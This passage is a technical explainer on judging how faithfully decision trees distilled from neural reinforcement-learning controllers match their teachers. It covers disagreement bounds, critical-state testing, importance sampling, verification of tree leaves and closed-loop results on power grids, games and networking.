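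A team could try to estimate the tree's loss without running it by summing, over the states in the network's recordings, the network's value minus the Q-value of the tree's action. As *Trust Region Policy Optimization* explains, this sum accounts for the first disagreement but not for any that follow. In the swamp, it gives the correct loss of 10 units. In the ordinary field, it gives 0.1, because the recordings contain only the first of the 100 mistakes in a bad episode.

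These bounds describe the worst case, and in many tasks disagreement does less harm. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reports experiments with neural imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The share of possible reward lost did not grow with episode length. The paper also proves that behaviour cloning can avoid quadratic growth if it penalises low probabilities for the teacher's recorded actions and uses the same policy at every step.

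Their proof assumes that the imitator can represent the teacher exactly, which a small tree usually can't. They also cover imitators that can't, by adding a penalty to the bound. But if each leaf returns one fixed action, that penalty is infinite unless some permitted tree matches the teacher in every state the teacher reaches. The theory therefore offers little reassurance about a tree with 100 leaves.

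Small errors can do much more harm when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in some control problems that look harmless, the loss in operation can exceed the error on the teacher's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. For example, if each step enlarges a car's deviation from its course by 10%, a deviation of one centimetre grows to about 117 centimetres in 50 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that no change to the learning procedure alone can prevent such growth, while errors appear to accumulate more mildly when the actions are discrete. The grid controller's 219 switches are discrete actions.

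### From disagreements to the risk of failure

Safety rules often limit the probability of a particular event, such as a collision or a blackout. Let $p_f$ and $p_T$ be the probabilities that this event occurs during an episode when the network and the tree are in control, respectively. We can bound the difference between them without Q-values.

Imagine running both policies from the same starting state, with the same weather, demand and breakdowns. The two runs are identical until the policies first disagree. If they never disagree, either both runs fail or neither does. The tree can therefore fail where the network succeeds only in an episode that contains a disagreement. Let $q$ be the probability of such an episode. Since $q$ is at most $H\varepsilon$,

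$$p_T \le p_f + q \le p_f + H\varepsilon$$

The same argument with the tree and the network swapped gives $p_f \le p_T + H\varepsilon$. When the tree replaces the network, the first inequality lets us apply the network's safety record to the tree. If the network keeps running and the tree is used to explain it, we need the second inequality to apply a proof about the tree to the network.

For this bound, $\varepsilon$ can be measured on either policy's states. Foster and colleagues prove that $q$ is the same whichever policy is in control, because both follow the same path up to the first disagreement. After that the paths separate, so the two disagreement rates can differ, and the smaller one gives the tighter bound.

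In the ordinary field example, $q$ is 10%. The network's recordings give $H\varepsilon = 100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$, which equals $q$. The tree's own states give $100 \times 0.1 = 10$, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it is above 1. The network's recordings are therefore the better source for bounding $q$, even though they gave a bad underestimate of the loss of return. A team can also estimate $q$ directly and without risk by leaving the network in control and counting the episodes in which the tree would have chosen differently at least once.

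The average has to cover every step of complete episodes, or a random sample of those steps, and the episodes have to start under the conditions the controller will face in use. The grid tree's 78.3% doesn't meet this requirement, because Dmitruka and Freivalds kept only stressed states. Agreement measured on evenly spaced states, which Dahlin and colleagues used for pole balancing, doesn't meet it either, nor does agreement on data pooled from several earlier versions of a tree.

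Even with the right states, the bound is hard to use. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, state it for drone controllers whose trees matched their networks in 97.9% of test states, and call it vacuous. Their episodes last up to 200 steps, so

$$H\varepsilon = 200 \times 0.021 = 4.2$$

and no probability can exceed 1.

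A full-length episode has 4.2 disagreements on average, but the share of episodes affected depends on how the disagreements cluster. If they were independent from step to step, $1 - 0.979^{200}$, or about 98.6%, of episodes would have at least one. If they came in runs of 42, with one run per affected episode, only 10% of episodes would have any. If they filled every step of the episodes they affected, that share would fall to 2.1%. Successive states tend to resemble each other, so real disagreements probably come in runs, and 98.6% is probably too high.

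Suppose the tree has a collision risk of 0.3% and the limit for the network is 1%, as in the drone study. That leaves a margin of 0.7 percentage points for disagreements. Under this bound, staying within the margin requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most $0.007 / 200 = 0.000035$, or 99.9965% agreement. That is one disagreement in about 28,600 steps, or 143 episodes. For the power grid, with 6,048 steps per episode, the same margin allows one disagreement in 864,000 steps, which is about eight years of operation at five minutes per step.

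### What an agreement figure can guarantee

If we don't know where the disagreements occur, the agreement rate limits the added risk of failure only when it exceeds $1 - 1/H$ for an episode of $H$ steps, so that there is fewer than one disagreement per episode on average. That threshold is 99.5% for a 200-step episode and about 99.98% for the three-week grid episode. At or below it, a tree could fail in every episode even if its network never failed, because one fatal disagreement per episode would be enough. Low agreement doesn't prove that a tree is dangerous either, as the example of the imitator that walks right shows.

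Above the threshold, the guarantee holds for every kind of failure, including kinds nobody thought to test for, because two identical runs have identical outcomes.

The agreement rate on states the network visits is useful, whether high or low, to someone who only wants to know which action the network takes. With 97.9% agreement, a person who consults the tree at a randomly chosen step gets the wrong action 2.1% of the time. The error rate may be much higher in the unusual situations that prompt people to consult the tree.

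Much lower agreement can be safe if the disagreements are harmless. By Lemma 2.1, the added risk of failure equals the average number of disagreements per episode multiplied by the average amount by which each one raises the chance of failure. With 4.2 disagreements per episode, the added risk stays within a margin of 0.7 percentage points if each disagreement raises the chance of failure by at most 1 in 600 on average.

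Suppose that outside a class $C$ of critical states, the choice of action makes no difference to the network's chance of failing later. Disagreements outside $C$ then contribute nothing to the sum, and each one inside it contributes at most 1. If $w_C$ is the share of steps that the tree spends in critical states, and $A_C$ is its agreement with the network there, then

$$p_T - p_f \le H\,w_C\,(1 - A_C)$$

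With 200 steps, 0.1% of them critical, and a tree that matches the network in 97.9% of the critical steps, the added risk is at most 0.42 percentage points, which is within the margin. If the tree matches the network in only half of the critical steps, the limit rises to 10 percentage points. Overall agreement could be 97.9% in both cases.

Both $w_C$ and $A_C$ have to come from runs in which the tree is in control, because its mistakes can make critical states more common. In the earlier overload example, they made such states a hundred times as common. The same increase here would raise the limit from 0.42 to 42 percentage points, even if the tree still matched the network in 97.9% of critical states.

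## How can disagreement in rare states be found and counted?

To limit the added risk of failure, a team needs to know how often critical states occur and how often the tree matches the network in them. Ordinary test sets contain too few critical states to estimate either well. The estimates also depend on which states the team tests, how it scores the actions, and what it counts as critical.

### Which states to test

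Suppose a decision tree for power-grid control matches its neural teacher in 99.5% of routine states, 85% of stressed states (the most heavily loaded line is above 85% of its limit but not over it), and 50% of emergencies (at least one line is over its limit). The table gives the overall agreement for four sets of test states.

| Test states | Routine | Stressed | Emergency | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
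| Visited by the network | 98% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| Visited by the tree | 90% | 9% | 1% | 97.7% |
| Evenly spaced | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70.4% |
| Visited by the network, routine states removed | 0% | 90% | 10% | 81.5% |

Emergencies are more common when the tree is in control because its mistakes cause some of them. They make up most of the evenly spaced set because most arbitrary combinations of line loads overload something, even though the grid would hardly ever reach those states. The example keeps agreement within each class constant, but in practice it would vary too. An emergency the tree caused may look nothing like those that occur when the network is in control.

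Someone who uses the tree to look up the network's actions in normal operation needs a score measured on the states the network visits. The formulas for lost return require a score measured on the states the tree visits. Testing only stressed states gives more detail where it matters, but misses unnecessary switching on quiet nights. Testing evenly spaced states can expose disagreements in states that neither policy has reached so far, but the average score doesn't describe actual operation.

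Evenly spaced states are also practical only for small problems. Dahlin and colleagues used ten steps for each of the four features in pole balancing, which makes 10,000 states. Ten steps for each of the 20 line loads in the small power grid would make $10^{20}$ states. The pole-balancing set also covered only the narrow range of speeds at which episodes start, so it probably left out fast-moving states that do occur.

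For a car-racing game whose states are images, the same researchers instead set aside a random tenth of the recorded frames for testing. Successive frames of a drive are nearly identical, so most test frames probably had a close copy in the training data. This may help explain why deep trees reached near-perfect agreement. The problem is worse for rare events, because frames from a single five-step emergency can appear in both the training and test data. Setting aside whole episodes avoids this overlap.

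### Comparing a score with a trivial policy

A tree that always does nothing can score 99%, so an agreement figure needs a baseline. The simplest is the agreement $B$ of a policy that always takes the network's most common action. The share of that policy's errors that the tree removes is

$$S = \frac{A - B}{1 - B}$$

If the tree and the constant policy both score 99%, $S$ is zero.

Dmitruka and Freivalds don't give this baseline for their grid tree, but their other figures imply a lower bound. If the test states reach the tree's largest leaf as often as the samples did (89.6% of the time), a policy that always made that leaf's switch would differ from the tree in at most 10.4% of test states. Since the tree agrees with the network in 78.3% of them, this policy would agree with the network in at least 78.3 − 10.4 = 67.9%. The tree would therefore remove at most about a third of the policy's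 errors.

Agreement is uninformative when a network's recordings contain only one action. *ReShap* (2026) compares decision trees and regressions as imitators of networks that play Atari games. In two of the games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, the recordings of one kind of network contained only one action, so any imitator that always returned that action would score 100%.

Scoring interventions separately helps when most states need no action. Suppose a network intervenes in 100 of 10,000 states. The tree intervenes in 80, matching the network's intervention in 60 and acting in 20 where the network does nothing. Overall agreement is 99.4%, but a tree that never intervened would score 99%. The tree reproduces 60% of the network's interventions (its recall), and 75% of its own interventions match the network's (its precision). The $F_1$ score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.67 here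 and zero for a tree that does nothing. Bastani, Kim and Bastani used $F_1$ to measure fidelity on a medical task in which only 11.8% of patients had the disease.

Continuous actions need a measure of distance instead. On a pendulum-swinging task, Bastani, Kim and Bastani reported a mean squared error of 0.56 for their tree and 1.66 for one fitted by CART. The square roots, about 0.75 and 1.29, give the typical errors in the units of the action. Whether these errors are large depends on the range of available actions.

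A mean can also hide one dangerous error. If a tree's steering is off by 0.1 degrees in 999 states and by 20 degrees in one, its mean squared error is about 0.41, the same as that of a tree that is off by 0.64 degrees everywhere. The maximum error distinguishes the two trees, but the largest error in a sample can't exceed the largest error across all states, and it may keep growing as the team tests more states.

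Neither measure captures how actions follow one another. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree that balanced a pole using a few fixed force levels closely matched its network on recorded states. When the tree controlled the pole itself, it switched rapidly between opposite forces where the network had pushed smoothly. The pole stayed up in all 50 test episodes, but such switching could wear out a real motor.

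### Which states count as critical

One way to identify critical states is by the spread of Q-values. Bastani and colleagues score each state by how much return the worst available action would lose:

$$c(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The score is 4,500 in the earlier example of a line two steps into an overload, and close to zero on a quiet night. A team can call a state critical if its score exceeds a threshold.

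The score depends only on the worst action. If one of the 219 switches would black out the grid and the other 218 are harmless, the state scores 4,500, the same as a state in which only one switch prevents a blackout. A tree is unlikely to choose badly in the first state, and with so many switches, nearly every state may have a disastrous one. The gap between the best and second-best actions avoids this problem, but it would be small even in an emergency in which two switches work and 217 don't.

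Q-values are estimates, and they are least reliable in rare states. Some training methods don't produce them at all. For those methods, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action, which reflects the network's confidence more than the action's consequences. If a network gives its most likely action 99% in a harmless state and its least likely action one in a million, the score is $\ln(0.99/0.000001)$, or about 13.8. If it gives two switches about 50% each in an emergency and its least likely action one in 10,000, the score is only about 8.5.

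A physical margin doesn't rely on the network's estimates. Dmitruka and Freivalds use line loading above 85%, slightly below the roughly 90% at which intervention usually begins. For vehicles, the margin might be the time left before a collision at current speeds, or the braking force needed to avoid one. Engineers can check such a rule against sensor readings, and it applies equally to both policies.

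But the choice of action may not matter even when the margin is small. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, studied nine simulated truck collisions. In four of them, avoiding the crash would at some point have required more braking than the truck was capable of. A state like that is dangerous but not critical, because every action leads to the same crash. On average, the trucks crossed that braking limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, whereas a threshold of 1.5 seconds to collision gave 2.24 seconds of warning. The decisive action may come even earlier, while the margin still looks comfortable. For example, a switch made on a power grid during a quiet afternoon could leave no good options in the evening peak.

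A team can combine the two approaches by using a generous physical margin to select candidates, then simulating several actions from each one to see whether the outcomes differ. It should settle the definition before looking at where the policies disagree, or it may choose a threshold that makes the tree look more faithful than it is.

### When few disagreements are critical

When critical states are rare, a tree can disagree with its teacher in many of them even if they account for only a small share of all disagreements. Suppose the policies disagree in 2% of all states, 7% of those disagreements are in critical states, and critical states make up 1% of all states. Out of 100,000 states, the policies disagree in 2,000, and 140 of those are critical. There are 1,000 critical states in total, so the tree disagrees with its teacher in 14% of them.

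In general, if $\varepsilon$ is the overall disagreement rate, $d_C$ the share of disagreements that are critical, and $w_C$ the share of all states that are critical, then

$$1 - A_C = \frac{\varepsilon\, d_C}{w_C}$$

The result is very sensitive to $w_C$. If critical states made up 7% of all states, agreement in them would be 98%, the same as everywhere else. If they made up 0.2%, it would be 30%. Farooq and Iqbal report similar figures for their drones, with 2.1% disagreement, 7% of which occurred close to another drone. We can't tell from these figures how well the trees match the networks at close range without also knowing how often drones come that close.

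### How many critical states are enough

Suppose a team tests $n$ independent critical states and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The team can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5%. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, the highest rate it can't rule out is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 critical states with no disagreements. One disagreement raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the team would then need roughly 475 states. The same formula applies to whole episodes, so the 50 successful pole-balancing episodes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

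If critical states make up 0.2% of steps, collecting 300 of them takes 150,000 steps. At five minutes per step, that is about 1.4 years of grid operation. But the 300 states also have to be independent, and critical states tend to come in runs. If each emergency lasts six steps and the team counts only one state from each, it needs 900,000 steps, or about 8.6 years.

Simulation shortens the wait. The grid tree ran for 472,802 steps in about 24 minutes, so 900,000 steps would take about 45 minutes. But at the tree's average of 4,728 steps per episode, that run would use about 190 of the 200 episodes that Dmitruka and Freivalds set aside for testing, and repeating episodes doesn't provide new weather or demand. More realistic simulators can also be much slower. Warner and colleagues needed 26 hours for 2,000 short episodes in which a car cuts in front of a truck.

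### Searching for rare disagreements

Random testing is wasteful when nearly every test is uneventful. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand. With one of their networks, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 300,000 random episodes, as many as they had used for training, would still have had a 6.5% chance of including no falls.

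Rare failures can be found faster by training a second network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely a controller is to fail. In one study, the final controller failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the researchers trained the second network on records of the controller's earlier, weaker versions. They then drew many random starting conditions and ran the controller only from the one with the highest predicted risk. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from about 110,000 to 33 for a humanoid, and from 1,000 to five for a simulated racing car.

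Finding a failure doesn't show how common failures are, because the search deliberately picks difficult conditions. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each result a weight. Let $p(x)$ be how often condition $x$ occurs in use and $q(x)$ how often the team tests it. To estimate a disagreement rate, let $c_i$ be 1 if the policies disagree in test $i$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

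Suppose critical states make up 0.2% of all states, but the team draws half of its 1,000 test states from them. Each critical result is weighted by 0.002/0.5 = 0.004, and each routine result by 0.998/0.5 = 1.996. If the policies disagree in 70 of the 500 critical states and five of the 500 routine states, the estimated overall disagreement rate is (70 × 0.004 + 5 × 1.996)/1,000, or about 1.03%. The team also learns that agreement in critical states is 86%, whereas a random sample of 1,000 states would have contained only about two critical states.

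Uesato and colleagues prove that the most precise estimate comes from testing each condition in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the probability of failure from there. Using their predictor in place of $f$, they needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 using random testing. But if the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous condition as safe, the team will seldom test it and will often underestimate the risk. To correct for this, they propose running random tests as well, which at most doubles the number of episodes.

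Disagreements are easier to find than crashes because a team can compare the two policies in any state by computing each one's action, without simulating what happens next. Smaller trees distilled from the same network could also serve as the weaker controllers, since they probably disagree with the network more often and in related states.

Warner and colleagues recently applied these ideas to a more realistic system, commercial truck-driving software. They added errors to the truck's perceived position of the nearest vehicle. None of the 2,000 episodes with random errors ended in a collision. When they used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to choose the errors, about 95% of 300 episodes did. A second method, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, caused collisions in about 3% of episodes.

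These percentages measure how well the searches worked, not how often the truck would crash on a road. The adversary kept finding variations of a single pattern, and its errors were much less likely to occur by chance than the generative model's. The generative model found fewer collisions but a wider variety. A team that wants to list the different ways a tree departs from its network may therefore prefer the generative model, despite its lower success rate.

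*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) calculates that random testing would need about 280,000 episodes to find 100 failures of a Go2 robot controller that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes. The paper's importance sampling can also change conditions during an episode, and the episode's weight is then the product of the weights of its steps. Over 200 steps, a weight of 1.05 per step multiplies to about 17,000, and a weight of 0.95 to about 0.00004, so a few episodes could determine the whole estimate. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the starting conditions.

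*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimator with a stated error margin and confidence level for a finite number of samples. Such guarantees still allow a small chance that the estimate is off by more than the stated margin. A team needs a proof to show that a region contains no disagreement.

### Checking every state in a leaf

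The shape of a decision tree makes such proofs possible in principle. Each test on the way to a leaf sets an upper or lower limit on one feature. As Bastani, Kim and Bastani show, several limits on the same feature reduce to the tightest one on each side. The states that reach a leaf therefore form a box:

$$s_1 \le x_1 \le t_1,\quad \dots,\quad s_d \le x_d \le t_d$$

The tree chooses the same action $a$ everywhere in the box. Let $f_b(x)$ be the network's score for action $b$ in state $x$. The policies disagree somewhere in the box if the network scores another action higher than $a$ in some state there, so that $f_b(x) > f_a(x)$ for some $b \ne a$. A *network verifier*, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs, can search for such a state. If it proves that none exists, the policies agree throughout the box, including in states that nobody has recorded. Otherwise it may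 return a state in which they differ, which the team can confirm by running both policies on it.

In 2018, this kind of search was slow even for small problems. Bastani and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex on a network that played Pong from seven input numbers. For each of five states, they used four runs of Reluplex to look for the smallest change that would alter the network's action. Four of the states took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour. The same measurement on a tree with 769 nodes took under three seconds per state.

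Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked α,β-CROWN first in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. This program calculates limits on the network's outputs over a whole box. If the limits are too loose to give an answer, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. In the previous year's contest, it solved 91.3% of the problems in a set on power flow, but only 62.5% of those in a set on vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

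The competition's standard robustness problems have the same form as the leaf check, since the task is to find a point in a box where the network would choose any other class. The rules allow six hours for each set of problems, so a tree with 100 leaves would get an average of 3.6 minutes per leaf. The tree's boxes would probably be harder to check than the competition's, because robustness problems usually involve small changes around one point, whereas a leaf reached by testing five features lets all the others vary over their full range.

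A wide box also contains states that can't occur. A verifier might report a disagreement in which a busbar position is 1.4, or in which customers draw far more power than the generators supply. To exclude such states, the team can fix each busbar position in turn and add equations that tie generation to demand. The competition's older problem format couldn't express such linear constraints, but Ladner and colleagues report that a new version introduced in 2026 can. The new version should also handle oblique trees, whose leaves have slanted sides.

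Near-ties between two actions cause a different difficulty. Because computers round numbers, the same network can choose different actions on different machines when the scores are close enough. The 2026 rules therefore put a reported violation in a separate category if it holds only to within 0.0001. A team checking leaves could likewise ignore disagreements in which the network scores its own action only slightly higher, provided the team also checks that these disagreements are harmless.

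The grid tree differs from its network in more than a fifth of stressed test states, so few of its leaves would pass verification in full. It would make more sense to check only the critical part of each leaf, for example where a particular line is above 95% of its limit, and to split that region further when the check fails. With continuous actions, the verifier can instead look for any state in which the network's action differs from the leaf's by more than a chosen amount. If it proves that no such state exists, that amount is an upper limit on the error, which sampling cannot establish.

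None of these checks measures how often a disagreement occurs. A failed leaf might contain one bad state that comes up once a century or thousands that come up every week, and the size of the region where the policies differ is a poor guide to how often either policy enters it. But proofs can reduce the sampling needed. If they cover the leaves that contain 90% of the critical states encountered in operation, the team only has to sample the remaining 10%.

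Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, convert certain networks into trees that choose the same action as the network in every state, which leaves no disagreements to find. Verifying these trees was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the original network for the underpowered car in the valley, and twice as fast for pole balancing. Each test in such a tree uses a weighted sum of the features, so the tree would be much harder to read than an ordinary one. It could still be used to find where a readable tree disagrees with the network. They disagree exactly where a leaf of the converted tree overlaps a leaf of the readable tree that has a different action.

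## How is fidelity judged when the distilled policy is in control?

When a distilled tree replaces the network, a disagreement between them matters only for its consequences. A team choosing a replacement therefore needs to know how much return the tree collects when it runs the system, how often it fails, and whether anyone can prove that it avoids particular kinds of harm. Action agreement establishes none of these, but it is useful for diagnosis because each disagreement points to a state worth examining.

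### A tree that outlasted its teacher

Dmitruka and Freivalds tested their power-grid tree in closed loop, where its own actions determined the states it encountered next. They held out 200 of the simulator's 1,004 episodes from training and ran four controllers on 100 of those: the network, the 100-leaf tree, the random forest, and a baseline that never switches anything.

| Controller | Lasted 1 week | Lasted 2 weeks | Lasted 3 weeks (complete) | Mean reward | Lowest reward | Days per failure |
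|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 26 | 8 | 3 | 1,821 | −9 | 5.7 |
| Network | 72 | 53 | 37 | 4,530 | 590 | 21 |
| Tree | 85 | 72 | 59 | 5,584 | 596 | 40 |
| Forest | 85 | 72 | 59 | 5,581 | 596 | 40 |

The last column divides the total simulated time by the number of episodes that ended early.

In stressed test states, the tree had matched the network's most probable action only 78.3% of the time. When put in control, it completed 59 episodes to the network's 37 and collected 23% more reward. Nearly all of the extra reward came from lasting longer. Mean reward divided by mean episode length was 1.17 per step for the network and 1.18 for the tree, and even the do-nothing baseline earned 1.15.

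Dmitruka and Freivalds also report 99.9% agreement for the tree when a match among the three top-ranked actions counts. But a controller carries out only one action, and in a critical state the second-ranked one may cause a blackout.

The random forest is further evidence that agreement with the network is a poor guide to performance here. The forest matched the network in only 63.3% of test states, 15 percentage points less than the tree, so the two students must choose different actions in at least 15% of those states. Yet the forest survived for 472,804 steps in total and the tree for 472,802. Either those states seldom arise when a student is in control, or the choice between the two actions makes little difference in them.

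In one of the 59 episodes it completed, the tree briefly loaded a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator tolerates short overloads, so the episode still counts as completed. A team that wants to protect its equipment would have to record the size and duration of every overload separately.

### What the grid result leaves open

The network was not a strong baseline, since it may sometimes have drawn a poor action at random. Dmitruka and Freivalds report no run in which the same network always took its most probable action. If that version also completed about 59 episodes, the tree's advantage would come entirely from removing the randomness, and distillation would have made the policy readable but no better. The agreement figure has a related problem, because it compares the tree with the network's most probable action, which isn't always the one the network takes when it draws at random.

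A stronger baseline than doing nothing would also help, such as a policy that makes the tree's most common switch whenever a line passes 85% of its limit. By the earlier estimate, this policy would match the network in at least 67.9% of stressed test states, more often than the forest does. If it also kept the grid running as long as the forest did, the rest of the tree would have added very little.

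The totals don't show which episodes each controller completed. The network's 37 might all be among the tree's 59. At the other extreme, the tree might have failed in all 37 and completed 59 others. An operator who already trusted the network would want to examine any new failures one at a time, starting from the first state in which the two controllers acted differently.

The tree barely improved on the network in the worst cases. Its lowest reward in any episode was almost the same as the network's, and in one of the three episodes the researchers plot, all four controllers fail at about the same time. The researchers suggest that some cases may need a wider choice of actions or longer-term planning. The tree still failed in 41 of 100 episodes, or about once every 40 days of simulated operation, which no grid operator could accept.

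The 22 extra completions are probably not due to luck in the choice of episodes, since a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 to 36. But the interval doesn't show whether the difference would hold on other grids or if the researchers retrained the network. They call for larger sets of episodes and for tests with deliberate outages.

Such tests matter because the tree and the network rely on different features. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values, which breaks its link with the rest of the state. The most important feature was the load on line 11 for the network and the busbar connected to element 8 for both students. The tree can replace the network without relying on the same features, and engineers who think about switching in terms of busbars may find its rules easier to check. But the same busbar arrangement can occur with very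 different loads, and the researchers warn that the tree may then choose badly.

Busbar positions also reflect the controller's own earlier switches, so a tree that relies on them may have the same fault as the car that learned to brake when its brake light was on. The grid tree beat its teacher in these 100 episodes even if it has this fault, but an outage unlike any in the training data would be a harder test.

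### Agreement and performance in other systems

Results from two Atari games differ even more sharply from what agreement would suggest. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, built simple imitators of networks that play MsPacman and RoadRunner. They extended a method called SILVER, which looks for one state near the boundary between each pair of actions, and trained the imitators only on the network's actions in those states. MsPacman has nine actions, which gives 36 states, and RoadRunner has 18, which gives 153.

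A logistic regression matched the MsPacman network it imitated in 82.9% of states but played noticeably worse than the network. A decision tree matched its RoadRunner network in only 54.7% of states, yet played slightly better than that network. The games, networks and types of imitator all differ, so these results can't isolate the effect of agreement on play. They do show that no fixed level of agreement, such as 80%, separates good replacements from bad ones.

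The RoadRunner network may also have been easy to beat. In the *ReShap* recordings of the same two games, one kind of network always took the same action. Qian and Zhao also reduced every reward to −1, 0 or 1. If they used these reduced rewards to compare the tree with its teacher, the tree collected more rewards but not necessarily more points.

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents Metis, a system that distils networks used to manage internet traffic. One of these networks, Pensieve, chooses among six bitrates for each four-second chunk of a streamed video, based on recent download speeds and how much video the player has stored. A tree with 200 leaves matched Pensieve in 84.3% of decisions. The tree's average quality score, which falls when the video stalls or its quality keeps changing, was less than 0.6% below Pensieve's. The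 researchers attribute this small loss to the tree usually choosing a bitrate close to Pensieve's when the two differed.

The tree also copied one of Pensieve's faults. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best bitrate is always 2,850. The network chose it 0.4% of the time and otherwise alternated between 1,850 and 4,300, and the tree did much the same. A search for disagreements between the two policies can't find a fault they share, but a comparison with simpler methods can. On a 1,300-kilobit connection, a rule based on the amount of stored video scored 1.050, against 0.986 for the tree and 0.983 for the network.

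Meng and colleagues then deliberately made the tree depart from its teacher. They added extra copies of the neglected bitrates to its training data until these bitrates appeared about 1% of the time. The new tree's quality score was about 1% higher than the network's on average.

Action agreement also does not measure how long a policy takes to decide. Metis also distils AuTO, a network that schedules data transfers between servers. AuTO takes 62 milliseconds per decision, and short transfers finish before then. The distilled tree decides about 27 times as fast, so it could schedule 33% more of the transfers in one set of traffic recordings. When the researchers also let the tree schedule medium-sized transfers, average completion times improved by 1.5% and 4.4% on two sets of recordings, although its training had included no such transfers.

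These results come from a testbed with 16 servers and one switch. Meng and colleagues also ran the tree on a programmable network card, where a decision took about nine microseconds, but they did not deploy it in a production network. Speed does not help the grid tree, which acts once every five minutes. A simulated step took about three milliseconds whether the tree or the neural network was in control.

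A comparison of returns also depends on the test conditions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compares trees of 3 to 31 decision nodes with their teacher by average daily reward on 14 days kept out of training. Reward in operation is the right measure for a policy meant to replace its teacher, but 14 days can't cover the range of weather in a year.

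The size of the tree also matters if people are supposed to read it. In *LC-Opt* (2025), trees that control a data centre's liquid cooling earned nearly as much reward as their teacher, but the largest had 1,993 leaves and a depth of 28. An engineer could trace one of its decisions but could hardly check them all.

### Proving that a tree never loses

Test runs can easily miss a fault that appears only from a few starting states, as happened with the toy Pong tree. In this version of the game, a ball bounces around a frictionless box 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. Bastani and colleagues trained a network that earned the maximum reward of 250 in each of 50 games, and the tree they distilled from it matched that score.

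The researchers then used a solver called Z3 to check whether the tree could ever lose. It is enough to check a single bounce. If every ball that falls from the upper half of the screen is rising again within a fixed number of steps, it will go on to hit the top and fall once more, and the same result applies to the next bounce. The slowest ball they allow moves one unit vertically per step, so the limit is

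$$t_{\max} = \left\lceil \frac{2\,y_{\max}}{v_{\min}} \right\rceil = \frac{2 \times 20}{1} = 40$$

This check is manageable for a tree because each leaf moves the paddle in a fixed way and the ball travels in a straight line between bounces. The states therefore fall into a finite number of regions, and within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one. Z3 searches for a starting state from which the ball is not rising again after 40 steps, and if none exists, the tree can't lose.

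Z3 found a counterexample near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swings back and forth. The researchers studied it and located a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action. They added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there, and Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also worked, but that changes the game, not the policy. Each check took less than five seconds.

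The network did not share this fault, so at least one of their disagreements was harmful. But the repaired tree has been proved correct, while the network has only avoided losing in tests and might lose from some other state. Matching the network more closely would not have provided that proof.

Proofs depend on the formula and the model behind them. A programmer who reproduced the toy Pong result of Bastani and colleagues noticed that the printed formula for the ball's motion joins its rules with "or" instead of "and". Each rule applies only inside its own region and holds trivially everywhere else. Joining them with "or" would allow the ball to jump anywhere, and the solver would report losses that can't happen. This error could not have produced a false proof, so it is probably a misprint.

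The published description also omits the paddle's speed. The programmer first tried one unit per step and found that no controller could catch every ball, because the paddle needs to move at least 1.5 units per step. With a faster paddle and a larger tree, the check took about 38 seconds, but it still required an exact, piecewise linear description of the game.

A policy can earn a perfect return and still lack a property that engineers want. Bastani and colleagues trained another network to balance a pole on a cart, and both the network and the decision tree distilled from it earned the full 200 points. Neither was *stable*. A stable policy makes the system settle at its balance point from any state close enough to that point, but the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. A tree that copied this network perfectly would also have been unstable.

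The researchers therefore replaced the teacher with a controller from classical control theory that has stability guarantees near the balance point. They distilled it into a three-node tree with linear formulas in its leaves, then proved that, under a close approximation of the physics, this tree is stable whenever all four features start within 0.03 of their balanced values.

Dmitruka and Freivalds proved nothing of this kind about the grid tree, and the flow of power through a grid is harder to model than a bouncing ball. But some useful properties depend only on the tree's choices, so checking them doesn't require a model of the grid. A program could go through the 100 leaves and list every leaf that might rearrange a substation while that substation's cooldown timer is running. The tree doesn't have to be readable for such checks. The drone trees that Farooq and Iqbal distilled for verification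 have about 1,800 leaves each at a depth of 15.

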